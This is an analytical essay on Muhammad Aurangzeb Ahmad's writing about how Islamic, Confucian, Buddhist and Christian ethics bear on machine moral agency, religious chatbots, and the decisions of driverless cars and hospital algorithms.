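# Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad on religious traditions and machine morality

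## Ahmad's work and how he compares religious traditions

Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad is a computer scientist at the University of Washington. His professional research is on machine learning, much of it in medicine. Since 2016 he has also written about how religious traditions bear on artificial intelligence, drawing on Islam, Christianity, Judaism, Buddhism and Confucianism. He asks philosophical questions about whether a machine could ever be responsible for what it does and whether anyone could wrong a machine. He also asks practical questions about whether religious ethics can guide a machine's decisions and what happens when developers build scripture and religious law into chatbots.

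AI and Faith's profile *Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad* lists his main post as research scientist at Harborview Medical Center, part of the University of Washington. He also holds affiliate positions in computer science at the university's Bothell campus and in its Responsible AI group, and has a doctorate in computer science from the University of Minnesota. The profile lists his research fields as responsible AI, AI in healthcare, "algorithmic nudging" (software that steers people's choices) and personality emulation. An undated University of Washington eScience Institute page, *Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad*, lists him as a postdoctoral scholar at Harborview working on chronic critical illness, probably from earlier in his career. Aspen Digital's 2026 speaker page, *Muhammad Ahmad*, also lists work with AI startups and advice to governmental organisations on AI policy.

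Ahmad has been a contributing fellow since October 2019 at AI and Faith, an organisation whose projects on the ethics of AI are mostly interfaith. Its page *Islam* lists him as one of twelve experts on Islamic approaches to the subject. None of these biographies of Ahmad mentions training in Islamic law or theology. He writes as an engineer who reads religious sources, and his conclusions about Islamic law do not carry the authority of a jurist's ruling.

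Ahmad's writing on religion and machines begins with essays in 2016, and the web magazine 3 Quarks Daily has published original essays of his. The latest text appears to be a research paper, *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026). In between, he has discussed topics including a Confucian argument about robot rights and a dispute over whether *falah*, flourishing in the Quranic sense, can serve as a standard for judging technology. He appears to have written no systematic treatise that brings these pieces together, so readers have to piece together his position on a question from several places.

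A further difficulty is that Ahmad often sets out other people's arguments at length. In the chatbot paper, for example, he reports an experiment by Abubakar Abid, Maheen Farooqi and James Zou in which the language model GPT-3 linked Muslims with violence. He also makes an argument of his own, that chatbots tend to reduce real disagreement among Muslim jurists to a single answer.

In moral philosophy, a moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and bear responsibility for it. A being has moral status if how it is treated matters for its own sake. A newborn child, for example, has moral status but is not a moral agent. The machines discussed here are mostly large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. They learn from very large amounts of text to predict, and so to generate, text.

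The Islamic terms concern where guidance comes from. Hadith are reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did, second in authority only to the Quran. Fiqh is Islamic jurisprudence, the human work of deriving rulings from those revealed sources. A fatwa is a qualified scholar's answer to a question of Islamic law. Ahmad stresses that whoever issues a ruling answers for it before the community and before God. A fatwa in that sense needs a moral agent to issue it, so his legal and philosophical questions overlap.

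### "AI before AI" and the zairja

Ahmad tends to start with something that looks new and then look for its precedents. In the chatbot paper, he first discusses the Ottoman resistance to printing, the cassette sermons of the 1970s and the Quran databases sold on CD-ROM in the 1990s. He thinks chatbots differ from these because they generate personal, conversational answers that can resemble a scholar's judgment.

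In the essay "AI before AI," Ahmad goes much further back, claiming the zairja, a letter-combining device from medieval North Africa, as an ancestor of today's language models. The claim is his own, and it is specific enough to test if one knows how the device worked.

The best evidence is a worked example by the North African historian Ibn Khaldun in the *Muqaddimah* (1377), the introduction to his universal history. The example is very hard to follow, and Franz Rosenthal, who translated it into English in 1958, admitted that he could not see how the description fitted the table. Link (2010), in *Scrambling T-R-U-T-H*, recovered most of the procedure by counting letter frequencies, as a codebreaker would, to work out which signs came from where.

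The operator uses a zodiac circle, a table and a single verse called the "key poem". Twelve lines, or chords, cross the circle, with letters and numerals written along them. The table has 55 rows and about 130 columns, with a sign in most of the squares. Arabic letters double as numerals (*alif* is 1, *b* is 2, and so on up to 1,000), so the operator can turn any letter into a number and back.

The question in the example is whether the zairja is a recent science or an ancient one. The steps below follow Ibn Khaldun's account in *The 7 principles of Za'irajah*, with gaps filled from Link's reconstruction.

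1. The operator notes which degree of the zodiac is rising on the eastern horizon at the moment of the question. Here it is the first degree of Sagittarius. He copies out the letters on three chords (Sagittarius, Gemini opposite it, and Aquarius) and adds the letters of the question, which brings the total to 93. The total has to lie between 88 and 96.
2. He works out two numbers from the moment. Sagittarius counts as 4 and the degree as 1. A constant of 1 goes in as well, giving (1 + 1) × 4 = 8. The second number is 1 + 4 = 5.
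3. With the 8 and the 5 he finds a starting place in the table. Counting in fives, he passes three rounds before he reaches a square that qualifies. Three times three is 9, the number of the first cycle.
4. Twelve cycles follow. For each new cycle he adds 8 to the last number and, if the sum is above 12, keeps the remainder after dividing by 12, so the numbers run 9, 5, 1 and then repeat. Within a cycle he uses the number to count along the table, the chord letters or the verse, and writes down what he lands on. In the first cycle, counting nine squares in the table brings him to the sign for 400, which is *t*. Then 9 + 4 = 13, and the thirteenth chord letter is *w*.
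5. After twelve cycles he has 40 letters. Three closing rounds, which use the total of 93 and so bring in the length of the question, add seven more.
6. He splits the 47 letters into a group of 24 and a group of 23, then interleaves them: the first letter of each group, the second of each, and so on.

With the vowels added, the result reads as a rhymed Arabic verse. The verse implies that the science is ancient, since it says the secret was brought forth to Idris, a sage in the Quran commonly identified with the biblical Enoch.

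Link could not find a consistent rule for the movement across the table in the last few cycles. The text also gives no rule for the order in which the operator turns to the table, the chords and the verse.

### How far the analogy goes

Both the zairja and a language model turn writing into numbers, operate on the numbers and turn the result back into writing. They also share a closer resemblance, in that each uses its last output as part of its next input. In the zairja's second cycle, the operator has just produced another *w*. He looks up its place in the key poem, which is second, and doubles that to 4 because *w* has now come up twice. He adds 8 and 5 to that to get 17, counts 17 places through the remaining chord letters and lands on *alif*. A language model similarly adds each fragment of text it produces to the material from which it computes the next.

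It is harder to compare where the two get the sense in their output. Developers set a language model's numbers by training it on a huge body of text, repeatedly adjusting them so that the model predicts that text better. What it can do reflects regularities in how people write. The zairja's tables are fixed, and nobody has shown how their makers filled them in. Link is clear that the arithmetic alone could never produce intelligible language, let alone metre and rhyme, so the result depends on the two tables and the poem.

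The question itself also has remarkably little effect on the answer. On Link's reading, it enters mainly as a number of letters, and only near the end, when 40 of the 47 letters have already been written down. He multiplies 30 degrees by 12 signs by 9 permitted totals and gets 3,240 distinguishable situations. If that is right, two different questions of equal length, asked in the four minutes while the same degree is rising, would get the same verse. The zairja would then be an elaborate way of choosing from some 3,000 stored answers. It would differ only in size from a device that the orientalist Edward Lane found in nineteenth-century Egypt, where the soothsayer picked a letter blindly and then took every fifth one until they spelled out advice. Link finds it hard to believe that anyone would build so much machinery for that, and he points to an obscure remark in the sixth cycle which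 may mean that the letters of the question mattered more. Even so, nothing in the worked example resembles the way a language model's answer depends on what someone has asked.

The reader may also be supplying some of the meaning. Arabic script mostly leaves out short vowels, and Link notes that far more shuffled strings of letters can pass for words in such a script than in English. An expert may therefore be able to read a verse into a string of 47 consonants.

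As a claim about descent, "ancestor" fits the zairja's link to cryptography better than any link to language models. Several historians think the zairja was the model for the rotating paper discs of Ramon Llull, the Majorcan philosopher who hoped to convert Muslims with a universal art of combining concepts. Link traces the form from Llull's discs to Leon Battista Alberti's cipher disc of 1467 and then to the wheels of the Enigma machine. Language models come from the statistical study of text, and al-Kindi, who was counting letter frequencies more than a thousand years ago, is a better candidate for their ancestor in medieval Arabic scholarship. A count of how often letters occur in real writing is a very crude model of a language, and the zairja contains no such count.

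Link had already remarked in 2010 that artificial intelligence and the Arabic science of letters both aim to answer any question truthfully. The two must also feel rather alike to the person asking, who puts in a question and gets back a well-formed answer through a process that almost nobody can follow. Ahmad's comparison is therefore worth keeping as a precedent for how people treat such a device, but it fails as an account of where the technology came from.

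### Ibn Khaldun's criticism

The zairja is a useful precedent partly because Ibn Khaldun, a good critic, knew it at first hand. Irwin (2003), in *Al-Maqrizi and Ibn Khaldun, Historians of the Unseen*, describes him as ambivalent about it. Ibn Khaldun held that God alone knows the future, and he denied that the zairja could reveal it by supernatural means. He thought the answers followed from the wording of the questions. Yet no other technique of divination fascinated him as much. He inherited a zairja and went on studying it, and according to one North African treatise, he spun and danced on the terrace of his house when the verse about Idris came out.

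Ibn Khaldun also defended the device against sceptics who called it a fraud and believed that the operator composed a verse himself, then pretended to have calculated it. He replied that observers had watched the operation and found that it followed fixed rules. Link agrees with him, arguing that the final shuffle makes it hard to foresee where each letter will end up. But anyone with a finished verse can easily undo the shuffle by writing out the odd-numbered letters and then the even-numbered ones, and an operator who is free to choose where to look next has some room to steer towards the letters he needs. This doesn't prove fraud, but the sceptics had a better case than Ibn Khaldun allowed.

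His main criticism is that a method can follow strict rules and still give no access to the truth about the matter in question. His explanation fits a language model better than it fits the zairja. If Link is right, the wording of the question hardly affects the answer in his own worked example, whereas a language model does build its answer from the wording of the prompt and the patterns it has learned.

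Ahmad makes the same separation in his warnings about religious chatbots. Classical jurists distinguished definitive evidence from presumptive evidence and said which they were relying on. A chatbot's fluent prose can hide the difference, so that an invented answer, a weak hadith and a contested but well-established legal opinion may, as Ahmad puts it, "appear equally authoritative". As with the claims to know the future that worried Ibn Khaldun, people are inclined to trust a chatbot's claims to know the law because of how its answers are made and how they sound.

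### A comparison that changed his mind

Comparing traditions gave Ahmad a precedent in the zairja, and it changed his mind about griefbots, chatbots that imitate the dead. Personality emulation is one of his research fields, and he had already formed a view of griefbots when Chinese views of them led him to reassess it.

This example is better evidence for the method than the zairja is. A writer can nearly always find a historical parallel for something he already believes, and finding one doesn't test the belief. Here, another culture's way of thinking about the dead counted against a judgment Ahmad had already made, and he softened it. That doesn't show that the Chinese views are right, or that there is a single Chinese view.

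## Whether a machine can be a moral agent, have a soul or hold moral status

When Ahmad discusses machine morality, he starts from a functionalist argument: if something behaves like a human, people should treat it like one. Functionalism is a theory of mind on which a state counts as a pain or a belief because of what it does: what causes it, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour it leads to. The material underneath makes no difference. Ahmad uses the argument as a starting point and sets replies from several religious traditions against it. In full, it runs roughly like this:

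1. A mental state is whatever plays a certain role between what a being takes in, its other states and what it does.
2. A machine could have states that play the same roles as a human's.
3. That machine would then have a mind like a human's.
4. People should treat beings with similar minds in similar ways.
5. So people should treat that machine as they treat a human.

A functionalist doesn't have to accept the short version's step from behaviour to treatment, because behaviour is only evidence of the organisation behind it. A chatbot can write convincingly about grief because it has learned from what many people wrote about it. It can do this without having anything that plays the part grief plays in a mourner's life, such as keeping her awake at night. "Treat it like a human" is also ambiguous, because people both hold an adult responsible for what she does and care what happens to her for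 her own sake. A machine might qualify for only one of these.

Ahmad's example is the corporation, which the law already treats as a person, but it doesn't support the idea that similar behaviour calls for similar treatment. A company behaves very little like a human, and legislatures made it a person for practical reasons, so that it could own property and answer lawsuits. Nobody thinks that winding up a company harms it the way killing harms a human. The example does show that something without a mind can be a legal person, which matters to the question of how a court might one day treat a robot.

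### Virtue without relationships

Ahmad reports the philosopher Sor-Hoon Tan's Confucian reply that a machine which mimics virtue but has no real relationships offers only something transactional. Tan presented the argument at a conference in 2019. Seok (2024) summarises it in *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI*, and Ahmad may well have found it there, since the word "transactional" comes from Seok's own explanation.

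The reply relies on the Confucian idea that *ren*, usually translated as humaneness, is a quality of people in particular relationships, such as a daughter with her father or a teacher with a student. People cultivate it by living out those roles. Someone who copies a good person's words and gestures therefore misses most of what makes that person good. Seok adds that today's chatbots usually treat everyone in the same generic, anonymous way.

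A functionalist can answer that relationships have functions too. If a machine keeps a long history with one person, learns what she expects of it and changes its conduct accordingly, it is not obvious what is missing. Seok argues partly along these lines, saying that developers could build a Confucian AI by training it in specific roles instead of programming it with general moral rules. As Seok reports it, Tan's objection applies to current technology. It becomes a permanent barrier only if real relationships contain something that no machine could ever have.

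In Brand, Kutz and Winter's *Instrumente Gottes* (2025), a German collection on religious robots, Jonas Simmerlein proposes something that a robot's blessing might lack. A pastor who blesses someone is mortal and spends part of a limited life on the encounter, and the two become part of each other's history. A robot merely stores a record of the encounter. This seems to explain why a machine's blessing can feel empty. But Simmerlein admits he is assuming that robots have no subjective experience of time, so his argument about relationships depends on a claim about consciousness.

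According to Seok, Tan also makes the more practical objection that conversations with machines replace conversations between people. This would be a loss even if the machine were perfectly virtuous, so better technology wouldn't resolve the objection.

### Rites instead of rights

The business ethicist Tae Wan Kim developed the other Confucian reply with the philosopher Alan Strudler in 2023. In Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the work, Kim says that granting rights is only one way to address the moral status of robots, and that seeing them as bearers of rites could work better. Ahmad calls this solution elegant.

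A rite in this sense can be as ordinary as a handshake. When two people meet in the street, smile and shake hands, they coordinate the movement without either pulling the other's arm, and through it each shows that the other matters. Kim and Strudler think that people owe it to one another to do their parts in such joint activities, and that they can explain wrongdoing without mentioning anyone's rights. In an example they borrow from basketball, a point guard fails to pass to the centre, who is unmarked under the basket. The guard has let the team down and any teammate can complain, but the centre had no right to the ball.

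Kim and Strudler apply the same reasoning to Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot. An engineer who recklessly endangers Atlas while rehearsing for a nuclear accident fails in her role on a shared project. Kicking the robot to test its balance may be acceptable, but kicking it for fun is not, because that corrupts the person who does it. They prefer this approach to robot rights because they think rights set the parties against each other, as when a husband asked to wash the dishes tells his wife he has a right not to.

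The Confucian texts give the proposal only mixed support. Kim and Strudler cite a passage of the *Analects* in which Confucius compares his disciple Zigong to a jade sacrificial vessel, and they take it to mean that people become sacred through their part in a rite. A robot might become sacred in the same way. But Confucius also says in the *Analects* that a gentleman is not a vessel, and Seok presents that line as the main difficulty for any Confucian AI, since a vessel is a mere tool with a fixed use.

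The proposal is appealing largely because it is meant to show people how to treat robots before anyone knows whether robots are conscious. Kim and Strudler accept that the robots of 2023 lacked the mental and emotional capacities for rites, but they expect future robots to acquire these capacities if functionalism is true. In case it is false, they compare robots to mountains in Japan, which people respect without believing that the mountains are conscious. They argue that humans make robots in their own image and degrade themselves by abusing them.

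All this works fairly well as long as the robot feels nothing. But if Atlas can feel pain, the engineer who kicks it for fun has done something worse than damage her own character, and an explanation based only on her character and the team leaves out the victim. The basketball example has the same weakness because it concerns a missed pass. If the guard had elbowed the centre in the face, the centre would have a complaint that her teammates didn't share, and defenders of individual rights want to protect this special standing.

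Kim and Strudler also concede that Confucian role ethics works only within groups such as families and teams, and that elsewhere people should fall back on individual rights. A conscious robot mistreated by its own team would badly need those rights. If robots were found to be conscious, Kim and Strudler's account of rites could still describe how people and robots should behave together, but their advice to give robots no rights would no longer hold.

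### The elder-care robot

Kim's approach can be applied to Ahmad's example of a robot that looks after an elderly person. Suppose the robot brings an old man his medicine, helps him out of his chair and talks to him in the evenings. We would first settle what the care is for, and the duties would follow from that. The robot should do its tasks well and object if he tries to skip a dose, and he should be civil to it. If he throws a cup at it, he has failed in his part, much as the engineer did with Atlas.

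Suppose the care home erases the robot's memory when the contract ends. This may upset the old man, but it doesn't wrong the robot if the robot experiences nothing. If the robot is conscious, the erasure could be the most serious act in the story. The team's purpose gives no reason against the erasure, because the team's work is over.

The evening conversations raise another problem. Confucius called the "village goody man" a thief of virtue because he only puts on a show of it. A critic could say the same of a robot without feelings. Kim and Strudler reply that the village man's fault is hypocrisy and that robots needn't pretend to have feelings. That may be right, but a companion robot that tells a lonely man it missed him is pretending, unless it really did miss him. Their reply rules out much of what might make such a robot comforting.

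The old man's daughter also has duties, which matter a great deal to Confucians. *Too Perfect to Be Like a Human* (2023) warns that care robots may weaken the family's responsibility for its elders, which Confucians regard as an expression of filial piety. It also lists among the robot's shortcomings that it never becomes impatient. A daughter's patience is valuable partly because it could run out. *Confucianism and the Ethics of Social Robots in Eldercare* finds that the existing arguments for such robots do not justify them on Confucian grounds, but allows that they can be appropriate in the right circumstances. Whether or not the robot is conscious, one that does the lifting so that the daughter can spend her visit talking to her father is very different from one that lets her stop visiting.

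### Karma and ordination

Ahmad also reports a Buddhist argument that a machine has no volition and so generates no karma. The Buddha equates karma with volition in an early discourse, so treading on an ant by accident differs from stamping on it deliberately. If a machine never intends anything, the karma from the harm it does falls to the people who intended it.

For a Buddhist, whether machines can be moral agents depends on whether they have volition. One reason to think they don't comes from the Abhidharma, the scholastic Buddhist analysis of the mind, in which volition accompanies every moment of consciousness. Without consciousness there would then be no volition. This is a better reason for excluding machines than their lack of a self, because Buddhists deny that humans have a permanent self either. But it won't persuade anyone who thinks that machines might be conscious, and a functionalist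 can point to software that makes a plan and revises it when it meets an obstacle. Seok quotes James Hughes, who has written on robots from a Buddhist perspective, as favouring the cultivation of a robot's "character" through its dealings with a community. That proposal is hard to reconcile with a flat denial that robots could ever act with volition.

Even if the karma argument succeeds, it covers only moral agency. Under Buddhist ethics, people should not harm sentient beings. A person who tormented a machine that could suffer would therefore generate karma, even if the machine generated none because it couldn't choose.

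The Christian argument Ahmad reports is that a machine cannot be a priest, because a priest must be ordained and a church cannot ordain a machine. This is correct under Catholic law, since only a baptised man can validly be ordained. Brand and colleagues also point to canon law as an obstacle to robot priests. But the same rule excludes all women, and no one infers from it that women can't act rightly or that their treatment doesn't matter. Ordination doesn't require good character either, since Catholic theologians hold that a wicked priest's sacraments are still valid. So the argument establishes who may perform certain rituals in certain churches, but has no bearing on whether a machine is a moral agent or has moral status.

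Other communities have given machines roles in rituals without settling either question. Brand and colleagues describe BlessU-2, a converted cash machine with arms and a face, which blessed visitors to a 2017 exhibition for the Reformation anniversary. At the Kodaiji temple in Japan, a robot called Mindar represents a bodhisattva, a being on the path to Buddhahood, and recites Buddhist teachings. Ritual authority is harder to separate from agency in Islamic law, where the jurist who issues a fatwa is responsible for it.

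### The soul

Ahmad says very little about souls. He appears never to have argued that a machine could or couldn't have one, and the arguments he reports don't show that he holds either view. Ramy Abdin makes an explicit Islamic argument on the question in a chapter of *Instrumente Gottes*.

Abdin begins with the Quranic account of creation, in which God shapes a human being from clay and breathes into him of His spirit. On Abdin's reading, this breath gives humans a nature with three connected parts. The *nafs* is the self, which urges people towards wrongdoing, then reproaches them for it, and survives their death. The *ruh* is the spirit of life that connects them to God. The *qalb*, or heart, shapes their moral character, and sin stains it. Humans are weak by design, and their dignity lies partly in their ability to struggle against that weakness and repent. BaFID's *Between Mind and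 Machine*, a summary from Abdin's research institute, also makes this struggle central to the argument.

Abdin argues that a robot has none of these parts and nothing to overcome. He also draws on the Moroccan philosopher Taha Abdurrahman, who distinguishes analytical, moral and spiritual reasoning. Abdin regards an intelligent machine as a huge extension of analytical reasoning. He grants that it has some potential for moral reasoning but thinks it would need emotions and a conscience. He rules out spiritual reasoning.

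Abdin also thinks it unreasonable, as a legal matter, to place *taklif* on a machine. *Taklif* is the responsibility to obey God's commands, and it falls on people who are mature, of sound mind and able to comply. He asks whether the owner, the manufacturer or the programmer should answer for an unlawful killing by a military robot, and he thinks the question has not yet received enough attention in Islamic law. The fatwas he surveys deal mainly with what robots look like. Several forbid robots with a complete human shape, even those that only clean, because of the prohibition on making images of living creatures.

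The weak point in Abdin's argument is the inference that machines cannot be responsible because they lack a human nature. Muslim theologians generally hold that the jinn, invisible beings whom God created from fire, also have to obey God's commands and will face judgment. A being can therefore be responsible without being human, so Abdin has to argue from what machines cannot do. His borrowing from Taha makes this difficult, because Taha rejects the older view of reason as an essence in the soul and treats it as an activity. If Taha is right, whether a machine reasons morally depends on how it reasons, and Abdin is much closer to the functionalist than he seems to want to be.

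Abdin allows that a machine might carry *barakah*, or blessing, as other objects and places can. A believer might then have reason to treat it with reverence, but that wouldn't give it moral status, because the reverence would be for God's work through the machine.

### Bodily practice and the choice of values

David DeSteno, a psychologist at Northeastern University, offers a secular counterpart to Abdin's emphasis on struggle. In *Anthropic Wants Claude to Be Moral* (2026), an essay for The New York Times, he discusses Anthropic's consultations with Catholic clergy and other Christians about the moral development of its chatbot, Claude. He expects the project to fail because he thinks religion forms character through practice, which requires a body. Claude can learn any amount of scripture, but it can't fast, prostrate itself or sing in a congregation. DeSteno cites research linking religion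 to better health and well-being mainly among people who practise it, and much less among those who only call themselves believers.

The research on churchgoers is good evidence that practice matters for people, but weaker evidence about machines. Health and happiness are not the same as virtue, and a study of how humans improve can't rule out other ways for other things to improve. Giving Claude a robot body wouldn't settle the matter either. A robot can bow, and a Confucian would say that people learn respect by bowing properly, over and over. DeSteno may be right that repetition works on a human body in a way that training could never work on a machine, but the research on churchgoers doesn't give a reason to think so.

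Dana Humaid Al Marzouqi and Joanna Shields replied to DeSteno in the Taipei Times in May 2026. They agree that no one can make an AI virtuous in the way that spiritual practice transforms a monk. But they think DeSteno has misidentified the problem, and that the real question is who determines the values in systems that influence billions of people. They have a stake in the answer because they co-chair the Faith-AI Covenant, an initiative that brings religious groups together with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic.

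Their reply changes the subject more than it refutes DeSteno, but the new subject is more urgent. Quartz reported that Anthropic had invited Islamic, Jewish, Hindu, Confucian and other leaders to a two-day seminar on "Claude's moral formation". DeSteno would doubt that "formation" is the right word, but those who attended were helping to decide how a machine will answer moral questions. If the machine is not a moral agent, the people who shaped those answers remain responsible for them.

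## Turning religious ethics into rules for machine decisions

If people are responsible for what a machine does, they have to decide what it should aim for. Ahmad thinks a religious idea of the good can supply that aim, and from Islam he proposes *falah*, or flourishing. Muslims hear the word daily in the call to prayer, and it covers success in the next life as well as this one. WIRED UK reported a dispute about how to use the concept. Junaid Qadir, a computer engineer at Qatar University, and Amana Raquib, a philosopher in Karachi, use *falah* to judge which technologies a society should permit, while Ahmad uses it to specify the outcomes an algorithm should deliver.

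Raquib and Qadir make the test more specific by drawing on the purposes of Islamic law, a theory that owes much to the jurist and theologian al-Ghazali (d. 1111). Laludin and Ali (2006), in *Al-Maslahah (Public Interest) With Special Reference to al-Imam al-Ghazali*, explain that he defined *maslaha*, or public interest, as the preservation of religion, life, intellect, offspring and property. He also sorted interests into three grades: necessities, without which a society collapses; needs, which relieve hardship, as when the law excuses a traveller from fasting; and embellishments, which merely improve life. Software that diagnoses illness faster than a doctor but misses more fatal cases would fail the test, because its speed is an embellishment and preserving life is a necessity.

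Ahmad could accept that verdict, since the software also produces a worse outcome. The two uses of *falah* are compatible up to a point, because a government can ask whether to allow a machine and then ask what the machine should maximise. They differ on how much anyone can settle by counting lives, and Ahmad's two main examples rely on such counting.

### The hospital budget

In Ahmad's hospital example, an algorithm should save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget *B*, which is a standard optimisation problem. For each patient *i*, let *xᵢ* be 1 if the hospital treats her and 0 if it does not, and let *cᵢ* be the cost of her treatment. Assume that everyone treated lives and everyone else dies. The algorithm then chooses patients to maximise Σ*xᵢ* while keeping Σ*cᵢxᵢ* at or below *B*.

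Now suppose the hospital has $600,000 and five patients. Treating A, B, C or D costs $200,000 each, and treating E costs $300,000. The hospital can save at most three patients, and it can do this in four ways, by treating any three of the first four. E dies in every case because her treatment is more expensive. All four options score the same, so the algorithm needs a further instruction to choose between them, even if only to draw lots.

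The answer also depends on what the hospital counts. Suppose D and E are children who would each live another 60 years, while A, B and C are elderly and would each live another ten. If the algorithm maximises years of life, it saves two people instead of three. It treats D and E, for a total of 120 years, and leaves $100,000 unspent, because the best it could do with three patients is 80 years.

Both objectives are recognisable ways of preserving life, and the meaning of *falah* doesn't settle which to use. Ahmad's proposal therefore leaves most of the moral decisions to whoever writes the objective, who needs a view about age, cost and equal treatment as well as a belief that saving lives is good. Secular ethics has the same difficulty whenever it states an aim as a total.

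### Halving the deaths on the road

Ahmad's other example starts from 100,000 road deaths a year. If driverless cars halved that number, they would save 50,000 lives a year, which he thinks counts strongly in their favour. The 100,000 figure is best treated as an illustration, since about 40,000 people a year die on American roads and well over a million worldwide.

Ahmad's premise is now much less speculative. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November 2026. Ahmad's example assumes a smaller reduction, a halving, but it concerns deaths, which are much rarer than injuries. American traffic produces a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers covering Waymo's distance would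 have caused only about three. If deaths also fell by 82%, his 100,000 would become 18,000, but three expected deaths are too few to measure such a fall.

Total deaths can also fall while deaths in one group rise. Suppose pedestrians accounted for 20,000 of the original 100,000 deaths and 25,000 of the remaining 50,000. Deaths have halved, but walking has become more dangerous. *Algorithmic decision-making in AVs* (2019) raises a related problem about software that chooses between crashes. Minimising total harm leaves out fairness between people, and the algorithm may base its choice on characteristics that should be irrelevant.

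Qadir objects to machines that offer people only harmful choices. This is a weak argument against driverless cars, because human drivers get into the same emergencies and banning the cars would prevent none of the 100,000 deaths. It works better as a criticism of which options are considered. Ahmad compares human drivers with driverless cars, but a country could also lower its speed limits and run more trains. If those measures cut deaths to 30,000, using driverless cars to halve the original 100,000 would be the second-best policy. Asking what to permit, as Qadir and Raquib do, at least gives people a reason to look for alternatives like these.

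Raquib and Qadir also value driving because it can teach responsibility and empathy. That is a weak reason to weigh against 50,000 lives, and it would count equally against trains.

Much of the public debate concerns a narrower choice, made in the last second before a crash. Salaam Gateway (2018) introduced an interview with Ahmad by describing a self-driving car on a wet road, with a grandmother to the left, a young child to the right and no way to spare both. In the interview, Ahmad said it was time to discuss fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning from an Islamic perspective. A puzzle like the one about the car is a poor place to start. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) argues that engineers misapply philosophical dilemmas when they use them to validate a car's decisions. Philosophers invent dilemmas to find out what drives our judgments, so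 there is usually no agreed answer that engineers could use to judge the car's decisions. LaCroix's argument gives Qadir some support against forced choices, but it addresses a way of testing the cars and leaves open whether to allow them.

### Al-Ghazali's sinking ship

WIRED UK's report of the dispute also includes a case from *al-Mustasfa*, a treatise on legal theory that al-Ghazali finished a few years before he died. Everyone aboard a sinking ship will drown unless the passengers throw one person into the sea to save the rest. Al-Ghazali forbids this, so the case is a bad Islamic precedent for balancing one harm against another, even though it looks like one.

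Al-Ghazali discusses the ship while setting limits on arguments from public interest that no specific text supports. In a chapter of Arabi, Powers and Spectorsky's *Islamic Legal Thought* (2013), Ebrahim Moosa quotes his warning that anyone who follows notions of public interest inconsistent with revelation is making up law. Al-Ghazali allows a killing on such grounds only if the interest at stake is necessary, certain and universal.

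The case of an enemy army advancing behind Muslim captives passes. If the defenders hold their fire, the enemy will overrun the entire Muslim community and then kill the captives too, so the defenders may shoot. The case of the ship fails because the ship carries a limited number of people, and saving them is not like saving the whole community. Al-Ghazali adds that only a lottery could single out the person to be drowned, and he finds no basis in the law for holding one.

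If ten people are aboard, throwing one over saves nine, while doing nothing saves nobody. An algorithm that maximised survivors would always throw one person over. Al-Ghazali refuses, even though that person would drown anyway, so he can hardly support a rule that minimises deaths in an ordinary crash. He does weigh lives when a whole community is at stake, so he isn't an absolutist, but no car will ever face that situation.

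Al-Ghazali's ruling on the ship may be a bigger problem for Ahmad's car than for his hospital. A hospital that runs out of money fails to save some patients, which is different from drowning a passenger, so the ruling needn't extend to it. A car that swerves away from five people and hits a sixth is much closer to the case of the ship.

Contemporary scholars leave the question about as open. In *May One Commit Lesser Harm to Prevent Greater Harm?*, Sedick, who like al-Ghazali belongs to the Shafi'i school of law, answers a reader who asked about diverting a danger onto an innocent person. He cites the maxim that when harms conflict, one commits the lesser to repel the greater. He illustrates it with a story in which the Prophet told his companions not to interrupt a Bedouin urinating in the mosque, because stopping him would cause a worse disturbance. The harms in that story are far smaller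 than a pedestrian's death. Sedick adds that the maxim holds in general, not in every situation, and stresses the sanctity of life, but he never quite says whether one may divert the danger.

According to Al Haj (2025), in *Weighing Between Evils and Goods*, Islamic law permits a lesser harm for the sake of a greater good but forbids murder and rape even under duress. A programmer could turn this into a two-step procedure that rules out every option amounting to murder, then picks the least harmful of the rest. The second step is Ahmad's optimisation. The first is harder, because somebody has to decide whether swerving towards one person to spare five is murder.

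Qadir later took up crash programming himself, with Ezieddin Elmahjub, a legal scholar at Qatar University. In *How to program autonomous vehicle (AV) crash algorithms*, Elmahjub and Qadir (2023) use *maslaha* to assess what a car should do when it cannot avoid a crash. They conclude that the classical jurists offer two views of how to preserve life. One resembles deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they would prevent something worse. The other resembles consequentialism, which judges acts by their results.

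A manufacturer that wanted to follow Islamic law would therefore still have to choose between two Islamic answers, on a point where jurists may legitimately disagree. Ahmad's reading of *falah* as an outcome to deliver fits the consequentialist vision. He needs an argument for preferring that vision, and he can't get one from the word *falah*, because a jurist on the other side would say that nobody attains *falah* by killing the innocent.

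### One word, different rules

Ahmad makes a broader version of this point. In his own view, fairness and privacy mean different things in Confucian and Western traditions. This matters to engineers because everyone can agree on a list of AI principles that still gives engineers incompatible instructions.

A story in the *Analects* shows how much ideas of fairness can differ. A governor boasts to Confucius of a man so upright that he testified against his own father for taking a sheep. Confucius replies that where he comes from, fathers cover for their sons and sons for their fathers, and that uprightness lies in this. A program that checks welfare claims might ask a son about his father's undeclared income. Under an impartial rule, the son should answer and the program is fair because it asks everyone, but under Confucius's rule, the son is right to keep quiet and the designer was wrong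 to have the program ask. Kim's proposal to give robots rites instead of rights also starts by putting relationships first.

People can also understand privacy differently, so two hospitals could truthfully say that their software respects privacy even if it handles the same case in different ways. Suppose the software has to decide who may see an old woman's cancer diagnosis. If privacy means an individual's control over information about herself, the software shows her the diagnosis and tells others only with her permission. If privacy belongs to the family as a whole, the software may tell her children first, as many Chinese doctors have traditionally done.

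The contrast is useful as long as nobody assumes that it divides countries neatly. China's 2021 data protection law gives individuals rights over their personal information that resemble European ones, and Western engineers disagree among themselves about fairness. Suppose a bank has two groups of 100 loan applicants, and 60 people in the first group and 30 in the second would repay. If the bank could predict this perfectly, it would lend to exactly those 90. But if fairness means equal approval rates, the bank has to approve, say, 45 from each group, which means turning away 15 people who would have repaid and lending to 15 who won't. An engineer has to choose between these rules, and either could be called fair.

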